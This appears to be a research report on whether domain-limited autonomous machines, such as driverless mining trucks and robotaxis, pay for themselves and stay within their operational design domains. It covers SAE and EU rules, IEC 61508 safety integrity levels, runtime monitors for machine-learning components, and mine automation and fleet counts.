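# Autonomous machines limited to one domain: do they pay, and do they stay limited?

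## What it means to limit a machine to a domain

A driverless truck in an open-pit mine carries rock along roads that the mine's staff have mapped, on a site closed to the public. A licensed driver may take a car onto any public road in the country, including unfamiliar ones, at night or in the rain. The truck's engineers faced a much smaller problem than building a machine to do all of that, because they had to provide only for the driving such a site requires. Where even that proved too hard, the mine could change the site.

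Warehouse robots and robotaxis (taxis without a driver) each do one job in a place that somebody chose for them or rebuilt to suit them. The owner gives up using the machine anywhere else, and this limit lets engineers finish and test it. The arrangement can fail if the machine leaves that place or if the owner finds that one place is not enough.

### The operational design domain

The chosen conditions are usually called the operational design domain, or ODD. The term comes from SAE International, an association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. Its voluntary document J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The first edition, published in January 2014, relied more on the term "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or creeping through a traffic jam. SAE International's *Taxonomy and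 Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), the September revision, made ODD the preferred term for many of the same uses. ODD is the wider term because one ODD can include several driving modes, as well as conditions that are not types of driving, such as daylight or a geographic boundary.

The wording that European law later borrowed is that of SAE International's *J3016* (2018). An ODD there is the set of operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". Restrictions of environment, geography and time of day all belong to it, and so do any traffic or road features that have to be present or absent. SAE International gives three examples:

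- a feature that drives only on access-controlled freeways, in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there are no roadworks;
- a vehicle that stays within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour;
- a truck that collects parts at a seaport and takes them along one set route to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day only.

The width of the ODD is separate from how much of the driving the machine does. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead, is Level 1 automation whether it works only at high speeds, only at low speeds or at all speeds. The ODD is limited in some way at Levels 1 to 4 and unlimited at Level 5, which in SAE International's terms means that the system can drive under any road conditions that a human driver could manage. Even a Level 5 car may pull over and wait out a white-out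 snowstorm or a flooded road. A Level 4 vehicle also needs no driver while it is inside its ODD, so a bystander who sees an empty driver's seat cannot tell from it how wide the vehicle's ODD is.

The manufacturer decides where the ODD ends. That is SAE International's position, and it is also the law in the European Union, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. The 2022 text admits only vehicles that work in a predefined area, on a predefined route with fixed ends, or in a predefined car park. Within those uses the manufacturer sets the boundaries, and the vehicle must be able to recognise them. The conditions it has to recognise include:

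- rain and snow, fog and mist;
- the time of day and the intensity of the light;
- road and lane markings;
- the category of road, for instance how many lanes it has and whether they are separated;
- the geographical area, where one applies.

Other rule-makers ask for much the same. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft called for manufacturers to describe geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). An ISO standard, *Road Vehicles*, sets a format for these descriptions. It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy and covers static attributes,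 such as road layout, and dynamic ones, such as traffic.

A list like this is less complete than it looks, because the conditions affect one another. The tightest turn a car can make depends on its speed, and a safe landing speed for an aircraft depends on the weather and visibility. Experts usually write the ODD early in development. The range of a single parameter can be obvious, but in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center consider many of the connections between parameters almost impossible to define beforehand.

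A learned component, which is software trained on examples instead of programmed step by step, makes this even harder. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers often use machine learning because they cannot fully describe the domain in writing. The conditions in the written ODD may then differ from those the training examples happen to cover, and both may differ from the inputs on which the trained model is accurate.

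### Leaving the domain

The conditions a system is designed for can end in the middle of a journey, such as when snow begins to fall or a crash closes the road. The system's fallback is what it does then, or when one of its parts fails.

Under the 2021 edition of ISO and SAE International's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a Level 3 system asks a person in the vehicle to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready. A Level 4 system cannot rely on a person to take over, so it must itself bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, that may mean stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder or driving back to the depot. In one example, a vehicle confined to a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder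 and summons help.

A system may be able to drive but not to perform the fallback. For example, a Level 3 feature may handle every traffic jam on a freeway and still have no way of getting past a crash scene. ISO and SAE International also allow the fallback to take the vehicle outside its ODD for a short while, so some of the most delicate driving can happen in conditions that the engineers never meant for normal use. A total loss of power may disable the system that was supposed to carry out the fallback. For that case, the taxonomy includes a separate function, which belongs to the vehicle rather than the driving system, that brings the vehicle to a controlled stop in its path.

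European Commission rules make these descriptions legal requirements. The vehicle must anticipate leaving its operational design domain (ODD) as well as detect when it has left. When it reaches the boundary, it must stop in the safest place available, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that rate from 50 kilometres an hour takes about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle may set off again only after a human operator or its own checks have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone.

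How safe it is for a machine to stop depends on where it stops. On a site without public traffic, stopping may cause little more than a delay, but on a busy road other drivers have to get around the machine.

Under guidance from the University of York, the developer should show that the vehicle is safe within its operating conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, the guidance is to consider restricting them further.

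### What keeps the machine inside

An ODD is a description, and a description does not hold anything in place. Three quite different things can.

One kind of limit is on ability. The machine stays in its domain because it cannot do anything else. Adaptive cruise control cannot turn off the motorway and drive into a town because it does not control the steering, and no error in its settings or instruction from its owner can change that. But if the driver steers into the town, the cruise control may go on holding its speed there. SAE International notes that a Level 1 feature cannot recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to keep watching. This kind of limit therefore fails when the surroundings change, or when somebody brings the machine to the wrong place, and the machine goes on doing its one job.

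A barrier, such as a fence, a locked zone or an independent cut-out, keeps the machine and people apart whatever the machine's software does. The European Commission lists one example, physical separation from oncoming traffic, among the restrictions that a manufacturer may need to include in a vehicle's operating manual. Barriers fail when a gate stays open, a relay sticks or a section of fence comes down. They also need doors so that someone can go in to repair the machine, and a fence doesn't protect a person who is already on the machine's side. A major advantage of barriers is that an inspector can check them without understanding the software. Engineers can rate the reliability of cut-outs on a scale called the safety integrity level.

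The same list in the European rules includes "no snow", which is a limit by rule. The vehicle could move off in snow, but it or the people in charge of it are instructed not to. Software, a contract or a law can enforce such a rule; for example, a driving system may refuse to engage outside its ODD. The limit holds only if the person or system applying it judges the conditions correctly and then complies. A sensor may misclassify sleet as rain. A dispatcher with late deliveries may decide that the snow is light enough, and a car owner may switch on driver assistance on a road it was not designed for. Nothing breaks, so people may not notice until there is an accident. If a whole fleet shares the software that contains the rule, one faulty update can remove it from every vehicle at once.

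These kinds of limit are easy to confuse from outside. A dedicated lane, for example, is a barrier if it has a high kerb but a rule if it is only painted. SAE International observes that when a driverless vehicle keeps to certain places or certain weather, the reason may be the driving system or the design of the vehicle itself. Many machines combine several limits, and it matters which one actually confines the machine, partly because some are much harder to change than others. Extending an ability takes engineering and new tests, and moving a fence takes a building crew, while changing a rule may take an afternoon.

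A narrow system is limited by its ability, because it can do only one task or a small family of tasks. A general model is a single trained model that people can use for many tasks, such as a large language model or a robot model trained on data from many different machines. Giving a general model one job does not remove its other abilities, so its owner has to rely on barriers and rules to keep it to that job.

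### Whether the arrangement lasts

In this report, a limited machine is technically stable if, through years of ordinary use, it stays inside its domain and stops safely when it reaches the edge or fails. It is economically stable if its owner profits from it as it is, without pressure to widen the domain or replace the machine with a more general one. That pressure might come from a competitor with a larger service area, or from the fact that development costs are easier to recover over more places.

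A machine might stay entirely within its limits and still lose money every year. It might also earn so much in one place that its owner wants to use it in ten. The manufacturer defines the operational design domain (ODD), so the owner can always ask the manufacturer to change it.

When a domain's boundary changes, somebody has to work out how much of the old safety evidence still applies, and this work is easy to overlook. A system's assurance, meaning the evidence and argument that it is safe enough, applies to a stated domain. The European Commission, for instance, calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Moving the boundary therefore also changes the driving conditions for the human drivers used in that comparison.

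Four questions bring this down to the level of a particular machine.

Whether the machines pay depends on the wages they save and on the owner's costs, which may include mapping the site, building the fences and hiring people to watch over the machines.

Whether a machine stays inside its domain is a question about what happens in use and which kind of limit keeps it there. A declared operational design domain (ODD) cannot settle this, because it records only what the engineers designed for.

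When a machine reaches the edge of its domain, crashes matter most, but harmless stops matter too. A vehicle that stops safely every ten minutes is not much use, so its owner has a reason to make it less cautious.

When a machine's domain is expanded, the manufacturer may gain sales and the owner revenue, while the added risk falls on workers or other road users who had no say in the decision. Sometimes a developer gains by narrowing the domain, for example by giving up night driving to get approval sooner.

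## Functional safety standards and machine learning

A mine that buys a driverless truck needs good reason to believe that the truck will stop when somebody is standing in front of it. Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on protective controls, such as this automatic stop, working correctly when needed. IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the basic standard for controls built from electronics and software. Several industries have adapted it into standards of their own.

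A heat sensor that cuts power to an electric motor before it overheats is an example of functional safety, according to a basic guide by IEC (2004). Insulation that can withstand the heat is not, even though it protects against the same danger, because it works without detecting anything. For the same reason, a fence around a group of robots is not functional safety, but a switch that cuts the robots' power when someone opens the fence's gate is. IEC treats functional safety as one of several methods and considers it more important to design hazards out.

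### From a hazard to a required reliability

Engineers who follow IEC 61508 start with a hazard analysis, which lists the ways the machine could hurt someone, including through faults and foreseeable misuse. For each hazard that needs a protective control, they define a safety function, which is exactly what the control must do. They then assess the risk to determine how reliable the function has to be, given how serious the injury could be and how often people are exposed.

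IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade. When the cover rises by 5 millimetres or more, the safety function cuts power to the motor and applies a brake that stops the blade within one second. The assessment considers how badly a failure could injure the worker, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often the worker lifts the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. In this example, it leads to safety integrity level (SIL) 2, which applies to everything the function depends on: the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake.

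Each of the four levels corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour for a function that works continuously or that people often rely on. The last column converts this range into the running time of one machine that never switches off.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | One dangerous failure in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 114 to 1,140 years |
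| SIL 3 | from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

A function that has to act no more than once a year is rated instead by the chance that it fails when needed. That chance must be below 1 in 10 for SIL 1, 1 in 100 for SIL 2, 1 in 1,000 for SIL 3 and 1 in 10,000 for SIL 4.

The engineers design the control only after they have settled the function and its level. The standard requires measures to prevent faults, such as reviews of the specification, and measures to keep the machine safe when a fault occurs, such as a duplicate circuit. Both become more rigorous at higher levels. The engineers then have to show that the finished control does what they specified. The standard continues to apply through maintenance and modification until the machine is scrapped.

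### A truck that must stop for a person

Suppose that a loaded truck travels at 36 kilometres an hour, which is 10 metres per second. The sensor and controller take half a second to react, and the truck covers 5 metres in that time. The brakes slow it by 2 metres per second squared, so it needs another 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. The safety function might then be to cut the drive power and apply the brakes when a person is in the truck's path and within 40 metres, so that the truck stops within 30 metres.

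On a wet downhill stretch, the brakes may slow the truck only half as hard. The truck then needs 5 + 50 = 55 metres to stop, so if it detects a person at 40 metres, it hits them at about 20 kilometres an hour, even though the sensor, controller and brakes have all worked as designed. The safety function is therefore only as good as the stated limits on speed, load, slope and road surface. A mine can regrade the road or lower the speed limit. It can also halt work in bad weather, which is one of the controls in *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice for driverless mining equipment from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum.

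The required level also depends on the site. Suppose a person ends up in a given truck's path once in ten years, and the mine will tolerate one collision in 10,000 years of that truck's operation. The stop may then fail no more than once in 1,000 times, which requires SIL 3. If a fence and a separate road for light vehicles reduce such encounters to once in a hundred years, the stop may fail once in 100 times, and SIL 2 is enough. The Western Australian code recommends separating driverless trucks from manned vehicles where possible, and suggests that mines consider separate roads for light vehicles.

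The truck also has a planner, the software that chooses its route and speed. Engineers have good reasons to keep the stop separate from the planner, although combining them would be cheaper because the planner already controls the brakes. Under the IEC's rule, when one electronic system carries out several safety functions at different levels without enough independence between them, the whole system must meet the highest of those levels. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) explains that the same applies to software. The program that carries out a safety function takes on the function's level, and so does any other code that the engineers cannot show to be separate from it. If the planner handled the stop, everything else in it, including the route-finding and the queueing at the loader, would also have to meet SIL 3.

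A single fault could also steer the truck towards someone and disable the stop at the same moment. So engineers give the stop its own sensor, a small controller and a direct connection to the brakes, and let it override the planner. The two systems are never fully separate, because they share the same brakes and road, and the same dust may cover both sets of sensors. For this reason the Western Australian code calls for layers of protection and for a system that shuts down to a safe condition when parts of it fail. Under the code, a driverless operation should also be at least as safe as a conventional one, even after the system loses communications.

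### Proof by clean hours

The engineers could try to prove the stop's reliability by running it and counting failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). When r is 3/T, this chance is e^(−3), or about 5%. A stop with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of running for T hours without a failure. After T hours without a failure, the engineers can therefore rule out rates above 3/T with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/T.

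*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies this arithmetic to the levels of IEC 61508. Showing that the failure rate is below one per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, takes 3 million failure-free hours. SIL 3 takes 30 million and SIL 4 takes 300 million. One truck running day and night would need about 3,400 years to reach 30 million hours. *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) cites a count of 1,070 driverless haul trucks worldwide in 2022. If all of them had run identical software without stopping, they would have reached 30 million hours in a little over three years. A single failure raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, which increases the hours needed by more than half.

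The count is valid only if somebody noticed and recorded every failure, the likelihood of failure does not change over time, and the software's future inputs have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Ladkin insists on "exactly", and gives the example of software with a maintenance mode that a certain combination of inputs switches on. The supplier's records contain no such combination, because nobody counted maintenance as normal use. A customer then installs the software in a setting that matches the records except that this combination occasionally occurs, and each time it does, the software stops doing its job.

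Software developers do not always know what their programs depend on, either. In another of Ladkin's cases, a developer who had tried to avoid any dependence on satellite positioning assured the assessors that the program did not use it. When the assessors jammed the satellite signals, the program soon stopped working properly.

An update weakens the count because the new program did not run for those hours. Strictly speaking, the count restarts at zero. A manufacturer that updates its trucks every month would need about 4,100 of them running without a break to collect 3 million hours on each version. The engineers can argue that an update did not affect the stop and that the stop's old hours still count. That argument depends on how the software is put together, and it is far easier to make when the stop is a separate device that the update never reached.

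A separate stop is also easier to test. Ladkin points out that protective functions often satisfy the conditions because they return to the same starting state after each use, so one use does not influence the next. Engineers can also count uses instead of hours when testing them. If the stop is allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 uses, 3,000 successful stops in a row give 95% confidence that it meets that limit. A team could run these tests on a track with a dummy, provided the dummy appears in the same positions, light and dust as the people at the mine.

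IEC 61508 does not require this kind of proof for software. It sets a failure rate for the safety function as a whole but, as Ladkin and Littlewood observe, it does not require anyone to demonstrate the rate the software has to achieve. It recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a developer adequately demonstrated the software's reliability to assessors, and they think such demonstrations should be routine. Critics therefore have grounds for saying that compliance proves that a team followed a process but not that the machine is safe.

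The standard has reasonable grounds for relying on process, but they don't show that the process achieves the stated rate. A software fault is a mistake already in the program, unlike a wire that wears out at random, and careful development is the way to keep mistakes out. Nor can a manufacturer have 30 million hours of operation before it sells its first truck. An annex does give guidance on judging existing software by its record of use, but Ladkin considers that guidance unhelpful. IEC has rewritten the annex for the standard's third edition, and voting on that part closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record.

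### What machine learning breaks

Functional safety standards start from a written statement of what the control must do. That statement takes two sentences for the blade's cover. A camera that must recognise people is harder to specify because nobody can write down which patterns of pixels are a person, so engineers train a neural network on examples. A reviewer can still check that the team followed its procedures, but can't compare the network line by line with a specification, because the specification does not exist in that form.

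Learned software also makes several kinds of mistakes, which need different remedies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operational design domain (ODD). A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but may appear in too few training images for the model to learn it. The model may also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. Checking the car's location would deal with the Chinese sign, but not with the other two problems.

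A machine can also receive inputs unlike its training data while staying in one place. Hodge and colleagues list causes that include a blurring camera, a worn sensor mounting that vibrates, and a program that expects temperatures in Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. Cameras will age even in a mine that is closed to the public and keeps its roads unchanged.

Traditional functional safety deals with parts that fail, but a detector can mistake a kneeling mechanic for a rock while every part of it is running normally. The car industry has a separate standard for such hazards, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality". As Haight and Burgess-Limerick summarise it, the standard covers systems that cannot perceive a situation, that react badly to variations in sensor input or the surroundings, or whose decision-making software behaves unexpectedly. It also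 covers confusing displays and foreseeable misuse. Mines have also had accidents in which every part worked as designed.

### Monitors and what they miss

One response is to leave the learned component as it is and put a simple monitor around it, like the truck's separate stop. The planner can then use any amount of machine learning, as long as a small program with hand-written rules can overrule it. Rules work well when an instrument can measure the danger directly, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or position on a map, but less well for recognising things. Dario and colleagues, whose 2026 paper tests monitors on a system that finds runways in images, point out that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. A monitor for such a task has no independent answer to compare with the network's.

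A laser scanner can detect something 20 metres ahead, but it may not be able to tell a person from a cloud of dust. A haul truck can be designed to stop for both, which is tolerable on a closed road because few objects should be there. In a city, a car that stopped for every object near its path would hardly move. A narrow domain therefore reduces the number of hazards and can also let a crude monitor do a job that would require learned perception elsewhere.

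Another response is to check continually whether the machine is still within its ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance apply this to a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while moving, in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025). They trace a collision back to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, rain, poor light and speed, and give each a measurable range. While the car is driving, a probabilistic network combines the current readings to estimate how far to trust the object detector.

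Software also refined the boundaries using simulated drives, but the rules it produced contradict one another. For the same light, fog and sun angle, one rule excludes every speed above about 44 kilometres an hour from the domain, while another allows speeds above about 57 if there is little rain. A car travelling at 60 in light rain is therefore both inside and outside the domain. People can spot such an error in six or seven printed rules, but they would have trouble finding it in a boundary encoded in a neural network's weights.

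Christensen and colleagues avoid neural networks because a learned detector would need its own training, safety argument and operational design domain. They instead compute the domain's boundary from recorded conditions with a fixed formula. Each recorded condition gets a score that is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 further away. For a new condition x, the method combines these scores into 1 − (1 − a₁(x))(1 − a₂(x))…, which is high if x is close to at least one recorded condition. If the combined score reaches a set threshold, the method treats x as inside the domain. When a condition known to be outside scores too high, the method makes the score of the recorded point that contributes most fall off faster with distance, and repeats this until the combined score is low enough.

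The method improves on a list of separate ranges because it can exclude combinations. High speed and a wet road may each be fine, but the combination scores low if nobody has recorded the two together. But the method can only use what someone measured, so if the mine never logged dust, the boundary will not account for it.

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. Dario and colleagues tried a simple version that measured four properties of each image, such as brightness and the amount of visible edges, and rejected images with extreme values. They tried it alongside two other monitors. A domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the normal range for landing, and a model monitor checked for unusual values inside the neural network after it had processed the image.

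Even the training images did not all fit the stated domain. Only 64% of the 12,212 images in a public runway-detection set were within the normal range for landing, and the team discarded the rest. The network then made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 test images. The three monitors together caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31% of the whole test set.

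The monitors rejected about 41% of all images, but the images they let through were only slightly more reliable. The network was wrong on 18% of those, compared with 20% of all images without the monitors, and on 24% of the images they rejected. With the model monitor alone, the error rate on the images let through was almost as low, and only 11% of images were rejected.

The team then degraded the test images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. The out-of-distribution monitor caught every error under medium or strong defocus blur, but only because it rejected every image. Under medium frosted-glass blur, it caught about 16% of the errors. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the model monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors.

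These monitors were deliberately simple, the team counted a runway as found only if the network's box overlapped closely with the true one, and a real aircraft would see a stream of images instead of one at a time. Better monitors will surely do better, but Dario and colleagues conclude that the systems are not available often enough for safety-critical use. The difficulty is general, because a monitor that rejects more will catch more errors but also stop the machine more often, and an aircraft about to land may have no safe way to stop.

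### How the standards are catching up

Standards bodies have begun to write rules for AI in safety-related systems, starting with a technical report that sets no requirements. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) separates three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. A truck with an AI planner and a separate conventional stop is guarded equipment. If the stop itself relies on a learned detector to recognise people, the AI is inside the safety function, and engineers will find it much harder to show that the system is safe.

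The successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for its first part at DIN, the German standards institute, lists the same three uses. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

The third edition of IEC 61508 clarifies how far the standard covers AI, human factors and security, according to IEC. It should be available in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment divides software into technology classes. Under this draft, IEC 61508 applies directly to Class I, which in TR 5469 means AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. It applies to Class II only together with the extra requirements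 of TS 22440. TR 5469 also has a Class III, for AI that no identified method can yet make safe enough, but the draft's statement of scope includes only the first two classes.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is a law, not a voluntary standard, and applies from January 2027. Manufacturers of most machines may assess their own compliance, but an independent body must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a component that keeps learning after it is sold. It is less clear whether it covers a detector that was trained once and then frozen, which is probably the kind manufacturers would prefer to sell. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design self-evolving control systems so that they do not make a machine act outside its defined task and area of movement.

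Mining has moved more slowly. In 2020 the Global Mining Guidelines Group, an industry body, published a guideline on functional safety for autonomous systems in mines. The guideline explicitly excludes perception systems and artificial intelligence, according to a review of the field by Haight and Burgess-Limerick, funded by the US government's occupational safety institute. In a 2021 white paper, the Guidelines Group acknowledged that functional safety is not sufficient for systems that use machine learning or rely on human behaviour.

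Haight and Burgess-Limerick mainly criticize the guidance for neglecting people. IEC 61508 allows a person to be part of a safety system, for instance by reading a warning and pressing a button, but does not explain in detail how to design for that person. ISO 19014, the version for earth-moving machinery, excludes such warnings from the safety-related parts of the control system because the outcome depends on how someone reacts. This simplifies the engineering, but the mine still has to rely on the person. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024), a white paper on designing mining technology around its users, makes the same criticism.

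The law in British Columbia takes people into account mainly by making them responsible. Anyone who enters commands or information into an autonomous system must do so in a way that keeps the equipment safe and under full control. The official notes extend this duty to people who survey the work area, restart a stopped truck or design the digital map. Haight and Burgess-Limerick could not tell whether the duty also covers the people who wrote the software. A surveyor can therefore be responsible for a truck's behaviour without having had any say in how the system presents information or catches mistakes. Haight and Burgess-Limerick recommend that mines, like defence agencies, analyse operators' tasks and likely errors before buying a system.

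### Whether the rules reward a narrow domain

Safety standards are one reason a narrow machine may be the better investment, because an owner who widens the domain has to assure the machine again. A new mine or a rainy season brings new hazards to analyse, and strictly speaking, trouble-free hours under the old conditions no longer count as evidence of safety. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum expects a review and acceptance tests after changes to the system. Even a new tool can mean reviewing the safety case. A robot arm that is safe beside a worker while it holds a sponge may not be safe when it holds a knife, which is why the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots.

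But the cost depends on what keeps the machine safe. A stop function that brakes for any object needs little more than new braking tests for a steeper road. A learned detector may need new training images, new tests and new monitor settings. This favours narrow domains, because those are where a simple stop function is enough.

Assurance can also give a manufacturer a reason to expand, because much of the work on a safety function, such as designing it and documenting it for an assessor, is done only once, however many machines use it. A manufacturer that stays narrow still has to repeat the rest of the work, because software updates and new sites require new evidence even when the written ODD stays the same.

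The rules also require less than the argument implies. When a manufacturer widens a machine's domain, IEC 61508 requires the software team to follow suitable methods again. This is far cheaper than running 30 million clean hours for every new domain, which hardly any manufacturer could afford. In mining, the 2020 guideline does not require even suitable methods for perception and AI, the parts most likely to go wrong when a truck goes somewhere new.

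## Driverless haul trucks in open-pit mines

The first commercial fleets of driverless trucks started work in Chile and Australia in 2008, according to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, twelve years before the Guidelines Group published its advice on functional safety. The industry calls the trucks, together with the maps, radio network and control room that direct them, an autonomous haulage system.

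### One load, from shovel to dump

More than 50 driverless trucks, each able to haul 300 tonnes, work at Greater Nammuldi, an iron ore mine that Rio Tinto runs in the Pilbara region of Western Australia. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* describes a visit there.

A driverless truck follows a mapped loop to a spot beneath an excavator's bucket. A person operates the excavator and loads the truck, which then drives to a stockpile or crusher. To get there, it needs its own position, a route and the positions of all the other machines, according to the mining consultant Aidan Ayres in a 2019 feature by the journalist Carly Leonida. It gets its position from satellites and its route from a digital map, which surveyors usually update every day and send out over the mine's Wi-Fi or mobile network. The other machines also carry satellite receivers and report their positions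 over the same network.

The control system reserves a stretch of the mapped lane, called a permission line, ahead of each moving truck. Drivers of manned vehicles can see these lines on a touch screen, so they can tell that a truck will turn before it does. The system also draws a virtual bubble around each manned vehicle, and the driverless trucks slow down or stop to stay out of it. If a manned vehicle strays onto a truck's permission line, the truck brakes.

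All of this depends on vehicles reporting their positions, so the trucks also have lasers and radars at the front and rear to detect other obstacles, such as fallen rocks. When these detect a rock on the road, the truck stops until somebody clears it, although a human driver might have steered around it and called for a clean-up. The detection isn't very discriminating, and on one tour a BBC reporter saw a couple of trucks stop because of rough road.

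At the stockpile, the truck relies on its map to locate the edge. Ayres gives an example in which trucks tip their loads on Monday, other machines dig the edge back on Tuesday, and the stockpile reopens on Wednesday. If nobody has surveyed the new edge, a truck could drive off it, because its map still shows Monday's. Because the truck's boundary is a line in a data file, it is a limit by rule, and its accuracy depends on the latest survey.

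Controllers in Perth supervise more than 360 trucks at Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, about 1,500 kilometres to the north, with roughly one controller for every 25 trucks. The trucks steer themselves, while the controllers plan their work, admit manned vehicles to the driverless zone, and deal with network outages, skids and breakdowns, sometimes all at once. An experienced trainer told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that "burn-out is a big thing", and a researcher they cite watched controllers go up to six hours without a break.

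A driverless truck stops if it loses its connection, as one did at Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in 2019. At Greater Nammuldi, every vehicle in the autonomous zone also has a red emergency button that can stop the whole system.

### Remaking the mine

Much of the work of automating a mine goes beyond the haul trucks. The network has to cover every place a truck may go, and every grader, water cart and pickup that enters the zone needs a satellite receiver, a radio and an emergency stop. According to an engineer whom Leonida interviewed, most driverless fleets up to 2019 worked in mines that the owners had designed for driverless trucks.

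The roads need particular care because the trucks follow exactly the same path every time, wearing down the same two strips of ground. They also don't swerve around potholes or slow down for dips. At Suncor's oil-sands mines in northern Canada, the trucks could dig themselves into deeper and deeper ruts when the roads softened in summer. Suncor and the manufacturer had to change the software so that the trucks could vary their path, as human drivers do.

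*Surface Mine Planning Adaptations for the Integration of Autonomous Haulage Systems* (Chimbwanda, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2026) reviews what mine planners have to change. For example, a bend that trucks take at 56 kilometres an hour should have a 5% sideways slope and be 60 metres long, including about 20 metres for the slope to build up and level out. Speed limits should change gradually along a road, because a truck that has not slowed before reaching a much lower limit may brake hard and lose traction.

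Engineers disagree about how wide the roads should be. The conventional rule for two-way traffic is 3.5 times the width of the largest truck, or about 32 metres for a truck 9 metres wide. Wider roads leave more room for manned vehicles, maintenance and recovering a stranded truck. But a ramp runs down the side of the pit, so each extra metre of width means cutting back the wall and hauling away more waste rock. Chimbwanda and colleagues think narrower roads are defensible where driverless trucks have a route to themselves. Even there, the roads need to be stronger and better drained because the wheel loads are concentrated.

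According to Ayres, mines commonly start by using driverless trucks to move waste rock in a separate area, while manned trucks keep feeding ore to the crusher so that the mine keeps earning. Staff calibrate the system and train in the separate area before the mine extends it.

One new Australian coal mine told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that its greatest challenge was the amount of training. Even the excavator operators had to learn to load driverless trucks. A mine in Chile interviewed more than 200 employees for jobs in its driverless system and accepted 80, giving more weight to commitment than to age. Training also has to continue as the manufacturer modifies the system, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*.

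### How many trucks there are

The most cited count of driverless haul trucks comes from GlobalData, a market research firm. Mining Technology, a trade publication, reports the firm's figures for 2024 and 2025, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) updates them.

| July | Worldwide | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
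| 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

In 2025, the number of driverless haul trucks was forecast to reach close to 5,000 by the end of 2030, but it passed that level within a year. China accounts for about 95% of the growth in the latest year. The fleet in the rest of the world grew by only 6%.

The 2026 count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers, and some of the rise in China may come from GlobalData finding trucks that were already there. Chinese suppliers report larger numbers. EACON's system is on more than 3,500 trucks worldwide, according to Langford, and its competitor CiDi has shipped more than 1,900, according to *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales* (Gonzalez, 2026). Together that is about 5,400, well above GlobalData's total for China. Some of those trucks work abroad, and some of those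 shipped may not be running yet, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

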